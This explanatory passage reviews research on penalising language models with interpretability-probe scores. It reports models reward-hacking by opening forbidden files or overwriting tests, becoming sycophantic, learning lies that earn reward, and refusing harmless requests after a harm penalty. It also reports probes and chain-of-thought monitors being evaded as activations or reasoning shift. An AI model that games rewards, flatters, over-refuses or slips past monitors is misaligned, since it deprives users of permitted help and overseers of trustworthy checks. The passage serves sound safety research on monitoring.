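
Goodfire tested this in November 2026 by giving a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model arithmetic puzzles and telling it not to open a file containing the target number (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*). Opening the file is an example of reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the developer didn't intend. Within ten updates, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of attempts in which the model opened the file from about 15% to 100%.

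The researchers then subtracted a probe's score from the reward:

new reward = task reward − λ × score,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model almost stopped opening the file and solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles honestly. A penalty based on a random direction had no such effect. The improvement carried over to chess puzzles with a forbidden solution file, which the model had not trained on. It opened that file in at most 0.4% of attempts, compared with 99% after ordinary training.

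Whether the original probe still worked depended largely on how training used the score. A developer can treat the score as a fixed grade and train the model to make high-scoring text less likely. Or the developer can backpropagate through the probe, so that training lowers the score by directly changing the activations the probe reads.

| Experiment | Original probe before | Original probe after | New linear probe after |
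|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden file, score as a grade (balanced accuracy) | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Forbidden file, training through the probe (balanced accuracy) | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful answers, training through the probe (AUROC) | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |

In the experiment on harmful answers, which used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the original probe's AUROC stayed at 0.84 to 0.86 when training used its score only as a grade. When gradients passed through the probe, its AUROC fell to 0.30 on one model after 400 updates, meaning it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. A new linear probe still worked because the activations still held the information in a different form.

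A low score did not always mean good behaviour, even when the probe read a frozen copy of the model. The most effective penalty cut harmfulness from about 0.7 to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the model refused 14% to 20% of harmless requests. With much longer training, the model produced moralising passages and repeated refusals, which also scored low for harm.

For sycophancy, Fel and colleagues penalised the model for relying on sycophancy when it learned to prefer one answer to another. With v as the sycophancy direction, x as an activation and m as the strength of the preference, they minimised the square of

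(v · ∇m) × (v · x).

The first factor measures how much the preference would change if the activation contained more sycophancy, and the second measures how much sycophancy the activation contains. The penalty is zero if either factor is zero, so the model can detect flattery without being penalised as long as the flattery doesn't make it prefer an answer.

DPO made an open model, OLMo 3, more sycophantic, although a language model judge found signs of sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the training examples. Removing 30,000 suspect pairs reduced the problem only slightly. The new penalty kept sycophancy close to its earlier level and preserved most of what the model gained from training. It also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. The original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a new linear probe separated the test cases perfectly.

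Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, puts these models at roughly 1/300th the size of frontier systems, and Fel and colleagues leave open whether the results hold in frontier systems. Their tests of the forbidden-file probes also used text that the model had written before the penalty, so they show that a probe can still recognise the old form of cheating in the trained model, but not that it would catch a new form.

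### When probe penalties fail

Wong, Engels and Nanda had less success with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026). They gave it coding problems in which it could earn the reward by overwriting the tests. With a simple penalty from a probe or a text judge, most training runs still ended in reward hacking. The model first exploited mistakes the probe already made. Later, once hacking was common, its activations moved away from what the probe detected.

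They also simulated monitors that made mistakes at random. Even at 70% accuracy, these did at least as well as real monitors that had been more accurate before training. A model can learn to exploit a monitor's mistakes only if they are consistent, which is also how lying earned reward in Cundy and Gleave's experiment.

The two teams disagree about whether treating the score as a grade is enough to preserve the probe. In Goodfire's experiments the original probe stayed mostly intact, whereas Wong and colleagues found that an ordinary penalty was enough to shift the activations. Training data may explain part of the difference, because Goodfire trained one of its probes on the same puzzles, while Wong and colleagues trained their first probe on other datasets. But training data can't be the whole explanation. When Wong and colleagues used a probe trained on their own coding task, it suppressed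 the hacking, but the activations still shifted in new training runs. A direction Goodfire derived from unrelated coding examples also worked.

In a medical task that rewarded the model for agreeing with patients, a simple probe penalty didn't reduce sycophancy. Wong and colleagues then lowered the probe's threshold, added easier questions, and discarded flagged answers instead of penalising them. With these changes, sycophancy fell by about 22 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the faulty reward. The probe remained weak in a third task, writing biographies. It caught 68% of the false answers in the probe's training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during the model's training.

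### Whether to train on a probe at all

According to Booth, the risk of losing a monitor has made training on internal signals taboo among some researchers. Fel and colleagues cite the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and a 2025 paper by Bowen Baker and colleagues for the view that developers should avoid such training altogether. Baker and colleagues penalised a model for writing in its chain of thought that it planned to cheat, and the chain of thought changed in ways that avoided the penalty. A developer who follows this view uses the probe only as evidence and responds to its alarms by fixing the data or the task.

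Goodfire argues that training on outcomes alone also teaches models to cheat, because it rewards a correct answer however the model got it. The company complains in *intentional design* that developers cannot steer a model while it trains. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* describes how Goodfire tries to make good behaviour the easiest way to lower the score by running a probe for made-up facts on a frozen copy of the model. Goodfire rents its interpretability tools to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in this approach. FAR.AI also hopes that detectors could eventually help produce aligned models, but cautions in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* that "the research is not there yet".

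A developer could train on one probe and keep a second out of training, which would partly meet both demands. Cundy and Gleave recommend such a held-out monitor, but the second probe may fail along with the first. When Goodfire trained through a probe at layer 19, the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards. Wong and colleagues found a similar effect with text judges: in three runs, the judge they trained against lost 43% of its accuracy, and three judges left out of training lost 30% to 34%. A second probe should therefore differ from the first in its training data and design as well as its layer, and the developer still has to test it.

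Training on a probe's scores is easiest to defend when the developer can check the result without any probe. For example, file logs show whether a model opened a forbidden file, and paired questions show whether it is sycophantic. No such check exists for a hidden goal that a model consistently denies. If the probe's score fell after training in that case, the developer would trust the probe somewhat less and still have no clear evidence that the model was honest, so developers should not train on deception probes for now.

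### Re-testing a probe after a change

A probe can also stop working when nobody has trained against it. The developer should validate the probe again after fine-tuning, a new model version, a new architecture or a change in traffic.

After a model changes, the developer should first run a fixed set of labelled texts through it and score the new activations with the old probe. If the old probe fails, the developer can train new linear and nonlinear probes on part of the set and test them on the rest, as Fel and colleagues did. If a new linear probe works, the information has only changed direction. If only a nonlinear probe works, the information is still present, but a weighted sum can't detect it. If both fail, the developer should try other layers and check the labels. A false statement that was a lie for the old model may be an honest mistake for the new one, so any label that depends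 on the model's beliefs needs new evidence.

The second step is to score fresh harmless traffic, since a fixed set doesn't reflect how customers use the product now. The third is to make new positive cases with the changed model, because the old ones can be very misleading. In the biography task, recall fell from 68% to about 30%.

The fourth step is to reset the threshold. Suppose that scores on harmless exchanges follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then gives a false-positive rate of 1%. If fine-tuning raises every score by 0.5, the AUROC stays the same, but the false-positive rate rises to 3.4%. A service with a million harmless exchanges would then have about 34,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. A threshold can also become too high. Many of the lies from Cundy and Gleave's most deceptive model scored below the old threshold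 but well above honest answers. A lower threshold would have caught them but also caused more false alarms.

Finally, the developer should compare the results with those of a probe that has never influenced training or the choice of model version.

| Step | Published support | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | Fel and colleagues re-scored fixed texts as training progressed | Doing the same across model versions |
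| Fresh harmless traffic | Google's probes had very different false-positive rates on different kinds of traffic | Repeating the measurement after every change |
| New positive cases | Wong and colleagues measured lower recall on newly emerging cases | Requiring new lies for each version |
| New threshold | Cundy and Gleave found lies just below the old threshold | Resetting it even if the AUROC hasn't changed |
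| Held-out probe | Cundy and Gleave recommend held-out monitoring | Also keeping the probe out of decisions about which version to release |

How much a developer has to redo depends on what changed, though this guidance is also mostly inference. If only the traffic has changed, the model still produces the same activations for a given text, so the developer can keep the results from fixed test sets and concentrate on re-testing harmless traffic, the threshold and any new kinds of attack. Fine-tuning usually doesn't change the length of the activation vectors, so the old probe will still run, but it may no longer detect what it was trained to detect.

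A new model version needs a new probe and a new choice of layer, even if the old probe happens to fit. A new architecture may also change where the evidence is. In a looped model, for example, the developer would have to choose which pass through the loop to read activations from.
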